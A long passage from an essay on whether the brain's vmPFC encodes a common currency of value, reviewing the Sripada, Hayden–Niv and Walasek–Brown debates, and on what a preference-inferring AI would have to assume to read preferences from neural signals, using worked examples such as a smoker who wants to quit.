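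Sripada uses the same idea to answer another objection. The brain seems to contain several systems that guide action, and their outputs may not be comparable. A planning system might give option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a system for routine actions selects B without assigning values. The brain can't compare these outputs directly, but it could compare how accurate, fast and demanding the two systems have been, and follow the one with the better record. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people relied more on planning when the rewards were higher, but only in tasks where planning improved the results. A fixed rule to plan whenever the stakes are high would not produce that pattern.

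This is decent evidence that people weigh costs against benefits when they decide how to think, but it doesn't show that they value the laptops on a single scale. The 23 euros in the example is the net benefit of using the price rule, and Anna could have that figure in mind without putting a value on laptop X. The reply therefore preserves a common currency for strategies, but not for goods when people choose by rules of this kind.

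### Learning what to do without learning what it is worth

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many learning algorithms store a value for every action, but some don't. Hayden and Niv describe the actor-critic method, which has two parts. The critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole. The actor learns tendencies to act, and adjusts them according to whether each result was better or worse than the critic expected. In the simplest case,

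new tendency = old tendency + α × (reward − expected reward).

Suppose four levers deliver 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal that tries them equally often comes to expect 2.25 drops. Pulling the third lever then brings 0.75 drops more than expected, which strengthens the tendency to pull it. Pulling the first brings 1.25 fewer, which weakens the tendency to pull that lever. As the animal improves, its expectation rises towards 3, so the shortfall from getting two drops grows from 0.25 to nearly 1. Hayden and Niv point out that the final tendencies may be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The animal can use those numbers to choose a lever, but they no longer show that the fourth lever is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

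Sripada replies that the value was there during learning. The rewards in the equation have to be single numbers on one scale, or the animal could not use the same rule to learn from food and from safety. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) makes the same argument about policy-gradient methods, which adjust tendencies directly and need values only for learning, not for acting. The paper traces this requirement to the goal that reinforcement learning sets for an agent, whichever algorithm the agent uses.

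That is a good reply to the claim that these algorithms are value-free. It also shows that the single scale is an assumption of the model. Describing an animal as maximising total reward builds a single total into the model, but whether the brain also represents such a total is still an open question.

Sripada's second, weaker reply is that the learned tendencies themselves convey information about value, because they pick out the actions with the highest expected value. But his own definition of a common currency requires the sizes of values or of the differences between them, and a tendency of 1 toward one action and 0 toward three others provides neither.

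Some experiments support direct learning of actions. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, 2023) compared how well the two kinds of algorithm fitted the behaviour of nine mice learning to collect a reward after a cue. The algorithm that learned actions directly fitted better than the one that learned values, with the same number of adjustable parameters. Altering the animals' dopamine also had several effects that value learning did not predict. A model in which dopamine set the speed of learning, instead of signalling the error, did predict them.

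Hayden and Niv cite a human experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people tended to choose an option that lost money on average over one that won money. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the options in one pair win 1 euro with a chance of 75 or 25 per cent, and those in another pair lose 1 euro with a chance of 25 or 75 per cent. After learning about both pairs, people choose between the worse winner, which gains 25 cents on average, and the milder loser, which loses 25 cents on average. They tend to choose the loser because they had learned to pick it within its pair and to avoid the other option within its own. Hayden and Niv conclude that value learning cannot explain this.

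Learning on an absolute scale can't explain this mistake, but people may have learned relative values instead. The winning pair averages 50 cents, so the worse winner is 25 cents below its pair's average, while the milder loser is 25 cents above the average of its own pair. Someone who stored these differences would wrongly prefer the milder loser to the worse winner, as would someone who stored only choice tendencies. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* reports that people learned relative values in a similar way, and that activity in the striatum tracked errors in predicting them. Relative values still differ in size, so results like these are clearer evidence against a stable scale than against graded values.

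Evidence on the teaching signal is mixed. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* describes two gambles that each averaged 0.65 ml of juice. One delivered 0.5 or 0.8 ml and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. When the researchers fed an animal's recorded dopamine responses into a learning model, the model assigned a higher value to the gamble with the wider spread, in line with the expected utility they had derived from the animal's choices. This supports Sripada's claim that value shapes learning, at least for different amounts of one reward.

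Other dopamine signals don't seem to concern value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to reward. Release in the nucleus accumbens tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as reward. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes a signal for errors in predicting actions instead of rewards. An animal could use such a signal to build up a habit simply by repeating an action, and Sripada himself lists such habits among the ways to act without a common currency. His claim that all reinforcement-learning algorithms use value may be correct, but it doesn't cover every way animals learn.

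A more general alternative uses no value function. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, an artificial agent solves a standard learning problem by acting to make its own expectations come true. These expectations serve the same function as rewards in other models, so it's debatable how far this approach removes the idea of value. Sripada cites other work suggesting that models of this type still need a value signal to explain human decisions.

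### Two job candidates

Walasek and Brown start from a different problem. A university is hiring, and has two candidates:

| | Research (h-index) | Teaching (rating out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 62 | 4 |
| Candidate B | 40 | 7 |

If academic A leads B by 22 points on the h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite someone's work, and B leads A by 3 points in teaching, then A is the better researcher and B the better teacher. According to Walasek and Brown, research and teaching are separate "covering values", meaning purposes that provide a standard for comparison. They argue that there is no higher scale of academic quality on which A's lead could outweigh, or fail to outweigh, B's.

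Trade-offs remain possible within one purpose. Suppose that each unit of extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 units, and each unit of conscientiousness by 0.4. A candidate who is one unit less extraverted can then make up for it with 1.75 more units of conscientiousness. They claim that this kind of calculation can't be made across different purposes.

If they are right, the university can choose by one purpose alone, or count the purposes on which each candidate wins. Sizes no longer matter, because "22 points better" is of no more use than "better" when nothing can convert the points. That leaves only rankings, which bring a problem that Kenneth Arrow identified in 1950 for voting. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining several rankings into one can always give a complete and consistent result while also meeting these conditions:

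- it accepts any set of rankings;
- its order for two options depends only on how the rankings order those two;
- if every ranking puts one option above another, so does the result;
- no single ranking always decides.

Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to one person by treating each purpose as a voter. They illustrate it with three flats, ranked from 1 (best) to 3:

| | Location | Rent | Size | Facilities | Decoration | Lighting | Parking | Total |
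|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Flat 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Flat 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 15 |

If the flats are compared only on location, rent and size, flat 1 beats flat 2 on two of the three features, flat 2 beats flat 3, and flat 3 beats flat 1. With all seven features, flat 1 has the best total and ranks first on the most features. But if someone else rents flat 2, flat 3 beats flat 1 on rent, size, decoration and parking, which are four of the seven features. The chooser's preference switches from flat 1 to flat 3, although neither flat has changed.

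The argument shows that choice by ranking can produce the inconsistencies that psychologists observe, but not that people choose by ranking. Walasek and Brown accept that the paradox can disappear if people have more than ranks to work with, or if the rankings fit together in certain ways. A person can also avoid the paradox by always choosing by the same purpose. Arrow's last condition rules out a dictator among voters, but letting one purpose decide can be acceptable, as when a department hires only on research.

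As evidence that comparison sometimes fails, some theorists cite experiments in which people chose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When the researchers offered "cannot compare" alongside "indifferent", people chose it almost 20 per cent of the time, mostly, it seems, in place of "indifferent". If Anna is indifferent between two flats, a 20-euro cut in the rent of one should settle the matter, but if she can't compare them, it may not help. Experiments that force a choice can't distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, and neuroeconomists get their exchange rates from such experiments.

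Easy choices pose a problem for Walasek and Brown's position. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives the case of a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, so she seems able to weigh the infection against the risk of miscarriage. Walasek and Brown reply that a rule without trade-offs could give the same answer. A rule that ignores all risks below some threshold would do so. But most people would probably accept a larger risk of miscarriage to treat a deadly infection than a mild one, and a threshold that rises with the severity of the illness works as an exchange rate between the two.

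Animals and people also trade across what look like different purposes. Monkeys gave up juice to look at pictures, and people paid for glimpses of attractive faces at measurable rates. These trades seem to count against Walasek and Brown's suggestion that evolution may have given us a liking for symmetrical faces and for high-calorie drinks without the ability to trade one for the other. Walasek and Brown could reply that some shared purpose, such as immediate enjoyment, covers both rewards. They interpret purposes broadly, and allow that even chalk and cheese are comparable as paperweights. But the broader a purpose is, the more it resembles the universal scale they reject.

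They therefore suggest that vmPFC activity may show how well an option serves the current purpose. Food, money and faces would all produce this activity when they serve that purpose, even without a common scale for comparing purposes. The experiment in which people chose the worst product fits this reading well, since vmPFC activity tracked how well each product fit the goal. Levy and Glimcher's result is harder to explain this way. Their participants considered food and money separately in the scanner, and vmPFC activity still matched the exchange rate from earlier choices between the two.

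### When a third candidate changes the result

Preference reversals look like the clearest evidence against a single scale. If A is worth more than B on a single scale, adding a third option shouldn't change that. Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency requires a fixed trade-off between attributes, and that reversals make sense if a new option can change which purpose people have in mind. They predict that the reversals will disappear if people know which attribute matters, for example if someone tells them to choose a phone for its battery life.

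Sripada replies that reversals refute utility as a formal summary of choices, but not value as a mechanism, because attention can affect how the values build up. He illustrates this with decision field theory, in which attention moves at random between attributes. While attention rests on one attribute, each option's running total rises or falls according to how it compares with the others on that attribute, and the chooser takes the first option whose total reaches a threshold. Suppose candidate A has the better personality and B the better work ethic, and that 100 employers split evenly between them. Then a third candidate, S, applies, who is nearly identical to A. For about half the employers, attention happens to favour work ethic, and they still choose B. For the other half, it favours personality, on which A and S are about equally good, so noise splits these employers between the two.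 The result is roughly 50 for B, 25 for A and 25 for S, so B now has twice as much support as A, though they were level before S applied.

The reply shows that a common currency can produce reversals. But Walasek and Brown's account can produce the same numbers. If each employer picks one purpose at random and takes the candidate who seems best for it, half choose B and the other half divide between A and S. We therefore can't use the effect to determine whether employers add personality and work ethic together.

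In Sripada's version, an option's value is also unstable. The scale may stay the same, but the option's position on it depends on what else is available and where attention happens to fall.

### What remains in the vmPFC at the moment of choice

Sripada's replies defend different hypotheses, and most of them don't require a signal in the vmPFC that ranks a snack against a mug:

| Where value enters | What a value signal could reflect during a choice | Does it rank the options? |
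|---|---|---|
| Only in learning | How good the situation is as a whole | No |
| In selecting a rule or system | How useful each rule or system is | No |
| In deliberation | The running total for each option | Yes |

An imaging study of learning, *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain mediate learning*, looked separately for signals of the value of situations and the value of actions. Among people who learned the task well, vmPFC activity reliably followed the value of the situation. A signal for the value of actions appeared there only at a threshold that didn't correct for the number of places tested. The critic in an actor-critic system would produce a signal for the value of situations but not for the value of actions. If Anna is looking at a snack and a mug, the critic's signal would be higher when both are attractive, but she couldn't use it to choose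 between them. The weaker result for actions doesn't show that the vmPFC lacks such a signal, since the study may have had too little data.

The ranking might take place elsewhere, in a different form. *Independent and interacting value systems for reward and information* reports that separate systems in the human prefrontal cortex represent the value of reward and the value of information. The two were combined in the striatum, where activity tracked the probability of choosing an option. This resembles the finding that monkeys' orbitofrontal neurons didn't combine water with information, although the monkeys' choices did. A probability is enough to act on, but it doesn't preserve all the information about value. In the choice curve given earlier, with k equal to 1, the probability of taking the better option is 0.88 whether the two options are worth 12 and 10 or 4 and 2.

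Recordings from single neurons suggest that both kinds of signal exist. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* tested whether cells that seem to encode the value of an action really encode something related. It used the sum of two action values to represent the situation and the difference between them to represent the tendency to choose one. Most of the cells in the striatum, frontal cortex and hippocampus that responded to action value also responded to one or both of the others, and a small number responded to action value alone. The overlap is partly built into the arithmetic, because

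V(A) = ½ × [(V(A) + V(B)) + (V(A) − V(B))].

A cell that weights the sum and the difference of two action values equally is an action-value cell, so mixed responses don't show that action values are missing.

The best evidence for a graded signal at the moment of choice is still the experiment in which weak currents in the monkey OFC raised the value of individual offers. It supports the version of the hypothesis in the last row of the table, though only for juices. Evidence that dopamine teaching signals are in units of utility, or that people choose their strategies sensibly, doesn't add to that support, because both could be true of a brain with no ranking of goods in the vmPFC.

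### Observations that would separate the two sides

One test, using only behavioural data, would raise candidate A's h-index from 62 to 90 and change nothing else. A would still lead on research and trail on teaching, so the rankings would stay the same. Employers who count the attributes on which each candidate is better, or who pick one purpose and choose by it, should choose A about as often as before. Employers who trade research against teaching should choose A more often, and a high enough teaching score for B should reverse that shift. Walasek and Brown could reply that a huge lead in research makes people think about research. That also predicts a shift towards A, but it doesn't obviously predict a steady exchange rate between research and teaching that also holds for new candidates.

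Neural recordings could distinguish stored values from learned tendencies to choose one option over another. Suppose a monkey that usually chooses between drinks worth 2 and 4 units is now offered drinks worth 10 and 12. Its tendency to choose the better drink should stay about the same, and a critic's single signal for the whole situation should rise. Only a system that values the options separately should produce a higher signal for each drink, with the better drink's signal still the higher of the two. The researcher would have to mix the two kinds of trial randomly so that the cells couldn't adapt to each range in turn.

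Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. If cells encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice shown together for the first time should produce the same pattern of activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. If cells instead encode the identity of each offer, there is no reason to expect the patterns to match. People value a bundle at less than the sum of its parts, and monkeys may do the same, so the single offer would first need to be adjusted to an amount that the animal treats as equal to the pair. Combining juice with a different reward, such as a picture, would test whether cells encode different kinds of reward on a common scale.

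Both sides have said what evidence would count against their view. Hayden and Niv accept that activity that adds up in this way, and stays the same when training changes an animal's preference but not its reward, would be hard to attribute to attention or to a planned movement. When they proposed the addition test in 2021, they knew of no one who had run it. Sripada accepts that strong evidence of choice by ranks or fixed rules in some domain would refute the common-currency view in that domain.

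## What must be assumed to read preference from the signal

If the strongest version of the hypothesis is true, the vmPFC contains a graded signal for each option while a person chooses. A value learner, an AI system that tries to infer what a person prefers, could then use brain readings as well as behaviour. How much the readings would help depends on how much behaviour leaves uncertain about the person's preferences, and on how much of that uncertainty the readings can resolve.

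### Many preferences behind the same choices

Anna drinks tea every morning and never coffee. The natural explanation is that she prefers tea and picks what she prefers, but she might also prefer coffee and reliably pick the drink she likes less, or have no preference and drink tea out of habit. Each explanation combines a preference with a way of turning preferences into actions, and all three predict the same choices.

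Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They describe a person's behaviour by a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if

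p(R) = π.

They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes this equation true. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores R and always produces π. So an observer who knew what Anna would do in every possible situation still couldn't rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no matter how an AI acts on Anna's behalf, some reward function would make its performance at least half as bad as the worst case. The AI can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits Anna's behaviour.

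One might hope to pick out the right explanation by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. The explanation from habit does very well on this measure, because it needs little more than a list of what Anna does. Reversing everything also costs almost nothing. If −p is the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative, then

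−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so a person who pursues R fits the data exactly as well as a person who perversely avoids everything that −R recommends. The second program is only a couple of minus signs longer.

The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer than the one from habit, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it, and their results assume a programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. But the reversed explanation is a problem even if they are wrong about the length of the reasonable explanation.

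The choice curve that neuroeconomists fit to bids and choices has the same ambiguity, because it depends only on k multiplied by the difference in value. Anna picks tea with a probability of 0.88 if k is 1 and tea is worth 2 units more than coffee, or if k is −1 and tea is worth 2 units less. Researchers avoid the second solution by assuming that k is positive, which is sensible but can't be inferred from her choices.

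Armstrong and Mindermann call premises of this kind "normative assumptions". They think people can judge one another's preferences in everyday life because they share many of these assumptions. A common one in machine learning is that people choose well apart from random mistakes. This assumption works badly when the mistakes are systematic, because someone who gives in to the same temptation every day will look like someone who prefers to.

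### Looking inside the chooser

Two planners that produce the same choices can work differently inside, so a brain reading might distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. Alice calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands.

She may be calling to win the money, having worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have both tens. Or she may be calling to lose, because she wants Bob and hopes to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. In that case she has judged from his manner that he does have the tens.

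If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards, and call if that chance was above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour, and call if it was below one half. But this works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents the chance of winning. The label in a program is at least a clue, but brain tissue has no labels, so the researcher has to supply them.

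Brain recordings add to the behavioural evidence because an acceptable explanation must then predict both what Anna chooses and the activity the scanner records while she chooses it. If her vmPFC responds more to tea than to coffee, and she switches to coffee when a current strengthens the response to coffee, then pure habit becomes a less plausible explanation, because it doesn't involve a quantity attached to each drink.

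Even this does not rule out the reversed explanation. Someone could claim that the signal measures how bad each drink is, and that Anna picks the worst. The direction of the activity doesn't show which explanation is right, since nearly half of the value neurons recorded in monkeys fire less as value rises. People reject the reversed explanation because they assume that Anna doesn't deliberately pick the worst drink, and they assume this even when they have no brain scan.

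To get from activity to preference, a researcher therefore needs a linking assumption, a stated rule that the measurement itself cannot supply. The simplest useful one is

preference for an option = a × reading + b, with a above zero.

The rule also has to specify where and when to measure the signal, and what the person is trying to do at the time. The values of a and b may change with what else has been on offer, because of range adaptation. Anyone who treats this quantity as the preference also has to justify choosing it over the brain's signals for expected pleasure, confidence and the urge to act.

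### Errors inherited from choices

Neuroscientists identified the signal by searching for brain activity that correlated with bids, ratings and choices. If those measures contain systematic errors, the search will favour activity that reflects the same errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they would pay for goods. Imagine that something similar happens to Anna when she bids in the scanner. The table gives what each item would be worth to her without the irrelevant number, and the activity of two invented brain areas:

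| Item | Worth to Anna | Her bid | Area P | Area Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | €2 | €4 | 4 | 2 |
| Chocolates | €4 | €3 | 3 | 4 |
| Book | €6 | €8 | 8 | 6 |
| Headphones | €8 | €7 | 7 | 8 |

Area P correlates perfectly with her bids, and area Q correlates at about 0.76. A researcher looking for the value signal would choose P, even though Q tracks what the items are worth to her. The researcher could first remove the irrelevant number's effect from the bids, but that requires assuming the effect is an error, which is the kind of assumption the scan was supposed to replace.

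Random slips do less damage than biases. If Anna sometimes presses the wrong button, the slips will tend to average out over many trials, and a signal fitted to her choices could be more reliable than any single choice. So a neural measure might well be less noisy than her choices but still reproduce their biases.

Hayden and Niv doubt that anyone could tell value neurons from preference neurons. They call this difficulty a "neuroeconomic relativity problem" because there is no external standard for calibrating value. If a candidate signal does not match a person's choice, one can conclude either that the person chose badly or that the signal measures something else. They add that choices also reflect influences such as a tendency to press the same button again or a belief that a source of reward is running out.

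The standard measures of preference don't agree. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely win. Suppose Anna chooses a 90 per cent chance of 10 euros over a 10 per cent chance of 95 euros, but bids more for the second gamble. The signal should be higher for the first gamble if it is fitted to her choices, but for the second if it is fitted to her bids. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when asked for them. If so, there may be no fact about which gamble Anna prefers before someone asks her.

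Attention can also distort the reading. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, discusses a model by Krajbich and colleagues in which people gather evidence for each option as their eyes move between them, and where they look helps to predict what they choose. Suppose that an option counts for only 70 per cent of its value while Anna looks elsewhere. If she looks at a mug worth 6 euros to her, and not at headphones worth 8, the mug contributes 6 and the headphones contribute 5.6, so the reading puts the mug first.

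Experimenters have shifted people's choices by changing where they look, which suggests that looking affects choosing. Petracca also reports the opposing view, that people look longer at things they already lean towards. If both are true, correcting the signal for attention would remove some real preference as well as some distortion. Confidence creates a similar problem, since it seemed to raise the signal in the recordings from patients.

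### Comparing one person with another

Even a perfect linear signal would leave the constants a and b unknown, so, like utility, it would have no fixed zero or unit. This is mostly harmless for decisions that affect only one person because neither constant changes which behaviour is best, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. But a positive reading doesn't show that Anna wants an item. To find out whether she prefers it to nothing, the researcher has to measure her response to getting nothing.

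A firing rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean zero value, because a fully adapted cell can stop firing at the worst option on offer, even if that option is very good.

The missing constants matter much more when a value learner has to choose between people. Imagine that Anna and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert, and that a scanner gives these readings:

| | Least wanted item | Concert ticket | Most wanted item |
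|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If equal readings mean equally strong preferences, Anna wants the ticket more. But perhaps everyone's strongest desires are equally strong, and Ben's signal covers a smaller range. The ticket then lies 40 per cent of the way up Anna's range and 67 per cent of the way up Ben's, so Ben should get it. Ben's blood vessels might also produce a weaker BOLD response to the same firing. Better equipment could correct for that, but it couldn't show that a given firing rate means the same strength of desire in two brains.

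The classifiers that Gross and colleagues transferred from one person to another don't provide the missing constants. *How Your Brain Makes Utilitarian Decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers in Munich and Zurich studied people choosing for others with conflicting preferences. They found that the vmPFC compares those preferences. The comparison takes place in the decider's brain, so it may show how Anna weighs Ben's wishes against Clara's. Another decider could weigh them differently, and neither decider's brain contains a scale that Ben and Clara share.

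An article in The Philosophers' Magazine adds that a neural scale for comparing actions wouldn't make its results morally right. People might agree to count everyone's range equally because they think this is fair. That moral principle would be a reasonable basis for giving Ben the ticket, but it wouldn't come from measuring his vmPFC.

### Wanting, liking and considered judgement

The obstacles so far concern how well the signal measures preference. Another problem is that "preference" refers to several things that usually, but not always, go together.

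In 1997, Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. The two can differ because people choose partly from memory, which is selective. Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman had found that when people look back on a pleasant or unpleasant episode, they give little weight to how long it lasted.

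The neuroscientist Kent Berridge drew a related distinction between wanting and liking. Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine stop seeking food, but when an experimenter puts something sweet in their mouths, they still make the facial movements that normally accompany pleasure. This suggests that an animal can lose the motivation to get a reward and still enjoy it. Berridge and his colleagues have argued that a person with an addiction can want a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

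Some experiments on the common currency used bids, which measure how much people will give up to get something and so are closer to wanting. The experiment with tastes and warmth on the hand used ratings of pleasantness, which are closer to liking. Hayden and Niv follow neuroeconomic theory in defining value by preference, and they acknowledge that the theory leaves liking out. A signal calibrated to bids could therefore measure wanting very well and still mislead a value learner meant to make someone's life more enjoyable.

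People also make considered judgements about what they should do, which may conflict with both. Petracca reports that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and Geoffrey Schoenbaum have suggested that decisions based on moral values don't involve the OFC's encoding of desirability. If so, readings from the OFC would miss some of what people care about most. The donation experiment by Hare and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for the vmPFC, where activity rose with the value people placed on giving to charity. But people can enjoy giving, so the experiment doesn't show that the vmPFC tracks a duty that someone would rather not have.

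Considered judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions changes the values people report. In another study they cite, some participants who heard an argument for the other side changed their minds about which choice was rational. A value learner that deferred to people's judgements would still need a rule for whether to use their judgements from before or after they heard the argument.

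The forum post *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* summarises a theory in which at least three brain systems compute values that feed into the final choice. Petracca describes a similar division into systems for automatic reactions, habits and goals, and gives the example of a diner who reads the dessert menu every time and always orders the crème caramel. If the habit system favours the crème caramel and the goal system favours fruit, the signal at the final stage shows which system has more influence on the choice, but not which one represents what the diner wants.

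### A smoker who wants to quit

Clara smokes, and says that she wants to stop. She is in a scanner with a cigarette on offer. Her vmPFC reading is 8 for smoking it and 5 for abstaining, and when the session ends she smokes it. Here are three accounts of what she prefers, all of which fit both her behaviour and her readings:

| Account | Reading of 8 for the cigarette | Reading of 5 for abstaining | What Clara prefers |
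|---|---|---|---|
| She would rather smoke | Preference of 8 | Preference of 5 | Smoking |
| A craving overrides her preference | Preference of 3, craving of 5 | Preference of 5, no craving | Abstaining |
| She gives the future half weight | 10 now, and half of −4 later | 1 now, and half of 8 later | Smoking today, abstaining next week |

If Clara would rather smoke, the reading reflects her preference. When she says she wants to quit, she may mean that she wishes smoking were harmless, or she may be saying what her doctor wants to hear.

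If a craving is overriding her preference, the signal correctly predicts what she will do, but 5 of its 8 units come from the craving. Armstrong and Mindermann, writing about inferring preferences from behaviour, remark that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

In the account with half weight, the reading is Clara's real preference at this moment. She counts future consequences at half their size and the pleasure of the cigarette in full. But when she plans for next week, the pleasure is in the future too, so it loses its advantage. The comparison becomes 10 − 4 = 6 for smoking against 1 + 8 = 9 for abstaining, and she sincerely intends to quit. When next week comes, the comparison will again be 8 for smoking against 5 for abstaining.

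Clara's actual readings don't distinguish between the three accounts, and repeating the same scan wouldn't either. Different readings could have helped. If they had been 5 for the cigarette and 8 for abstaining, and she had smoked anyway, automatic habit would have looked like a more plausible explanation.

Other evidence could distinguish between these explanations for Clara's smoking. A researcher might ask her today whether she will pay to have her cigarettes locked away next week. She has no reason to pay if she would rather smoke, but she does if she expects to give in to a craving or to put too little weight on the future when the time comes. To tell these last two explanations apart, the researcher could ask her to rate her enjoyment while she smokes. A strong craving with little enjoyment would support the explanation that a craving overrides her preference. Great enjoyment would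 fit the explanation that she puts too little weight on the future.

Decisions about money would help too. If Clara gives all future rewards half weight, she should take 20 euros today over 25 euros next week, but prefer 25 euros in a year and a week to 20 euros in a year. A craving for nicotine wouldn't produce that pattern. The researcher could also scan her after giving her a nicotine patch. If the reading for the cigarette fell from 8 to 3, craving would be the obvious explanation, though a person who would rather smoke might also lose interest in a cigarette after using a patch.

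Each of these tests has its own linking assumption. For instance, Clara might pay to lock up her cigarettes to please her partner, and her enjoyment ratings might reflect guilt. If several tests agreed, they would still make a good case for one account, because their assumptions are unlikely to all fail in the same direction.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if the tests were perfect. Suppose they establish that Clara gives the future half weight, so that she prefers smoking by 8 to 5 today but abstaining by 9 to 6 when she plans ahead. Both sets of numbers are correct, so further readings can't settle whether a value learner should hand her the cigarette.

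### The dispute over neural utility

Economists and philosophers have argued about these issues since the early years of neuroeconomics. In 2005, the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *The Case for Mindless Economics* that economic models make claims about choices, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. Noahpinion's *"The Case for Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes that they don't deny that psychology and neuroscience can be useful to economists, for example as a source of ideas for models.

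One of Gul and Pesendorfer's arguments concerns people like Clara. Econlib (2006) quotes a passage in which they imagine that drug addicts' purchases satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles like the one with the pear, the orange and the apple. The addicts would then behave as if they maximised a single utility, but an economist would plainly be wrong to conclude from this that their brains have no separate functions. Gul and Pesendorfer think neuroeconomists make the reverse mistake when they use separate brain systems as evidence against a model of choice.

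Econlib finds this argument stronger than their attempt to keep psychology out of economics altogether. Economists make assumptions about the probabilities people have in mind, and psychologists can test those assumptions. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that economists already rely on evidence other than choices, because standard theory has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal.

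Part of the dispute is about what "preference" means. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma reports that most philosophers of decision theory understand preferences as mental states that can't be reduced to choices, while many economists still treat them as descriptions of behaviour. If these economists are right, Clara prefers smoking because she smokes, and a brain scan can't reveal any further preference. This definition is workable for predicting cigarette sales but poor for a value learner designed to determine whether Clara's behaviour serves her interests.

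In *The Futile Search for True Utility*, Fumagalli (2013) distinguishes three notions of utility that appear in these debates and gives reasons to doubt that economists should base their analyses on a neural or psychological one. According to Petracca, Fumagalli's complaint is that neural utility has added degrees of freedom instead of making the older concepts more precise. For example, Clara's choices, enjoyment and brain activity may each favour a different option, and a theorist who can appeal to any of them can explain almost anything she does.

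Petracca criticises Padoa-Schioppa's "good-based" model, in which the brain compares the values of goods, such as two juices, before it plans a movement. In a rival model that Paul Glimcher originally proposed, the brain compares the values of actions, such as looking left or right. Recordings from the OFC seem to support the good-based model, because most cells there respond to a juice in the same way wherever it appears on the screen.

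Petracca thinks this evidence is less conclusive than it seems. Brain areas that control movement also contain value signals, which supporters of the good-based model attribute to attention or to planning after the decision. Their opponents reply that the brain starts preparing movements before it has decided. The experiments support a neat separation between choosing and moving partly because researchers design them to keep the two apart. When someone picks up two bottles of wine, reads the labels and holds them to the light, the choice and the movements are much harder to separate.

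He also objects to Padoa-Schioppa's proposal to define economic choice by its neural mechanism. Under such a definition, choosing a wine from a menu might count as an economic choice, while choosing between the same wines while holding the bottles might not. Few economists would accept that only one of these is an economic choice.

The dispute also affects what Clara's reading of 8 measures. If it measures the value of a cigarette, it should stay about the same when a friend lights the cigarette for her. If it measures the value of an action, it may include the routine of going outside and taking a break, in which case a value learner that gave her nicotine gum would have inferred the wrong preference.

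Neuroeconomists answer their critics by pointing out that knowledge of the mechanism can constrain theories of choice. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* (2015) shows that, under many conditions, simple rules that never compute a utility make the same predictions as models that do. Choices alone therefore can't prove that people compute a utility, but evidence about the mechanism could help distinguish between the two kinds of model. Critics of neuroeconomics still can't assume by default that the simple rules are more realistic. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, argues that the psychological mechanisms in several such models are also too demanding for real people to carry out.

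A mechanism can also lead to new predictions about behaviour, which even Gul and Pesendorfer would have reason to care about. For example, Rustichini and colleagues suggest that a change in the range of offers may temporarily bias choices. An economist could test for this bias without a scanner, but would have had little reason to look for it without a theory of how the cells encode value.

This is a good answer to the claim that brain data are irrelevant to theories of choice, but it helps less with reading preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, evidence about the mechanism narrows down the planner, but it narrows down the reward function only after someone decides which part of the mechanism to count as the preference. Researchers could map every step from the sight of the cigarette to the movement of Clara's hand and still disagree about whether she wanted to smoke it.

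## Attempts and proposals to use neural value as a measure of preference

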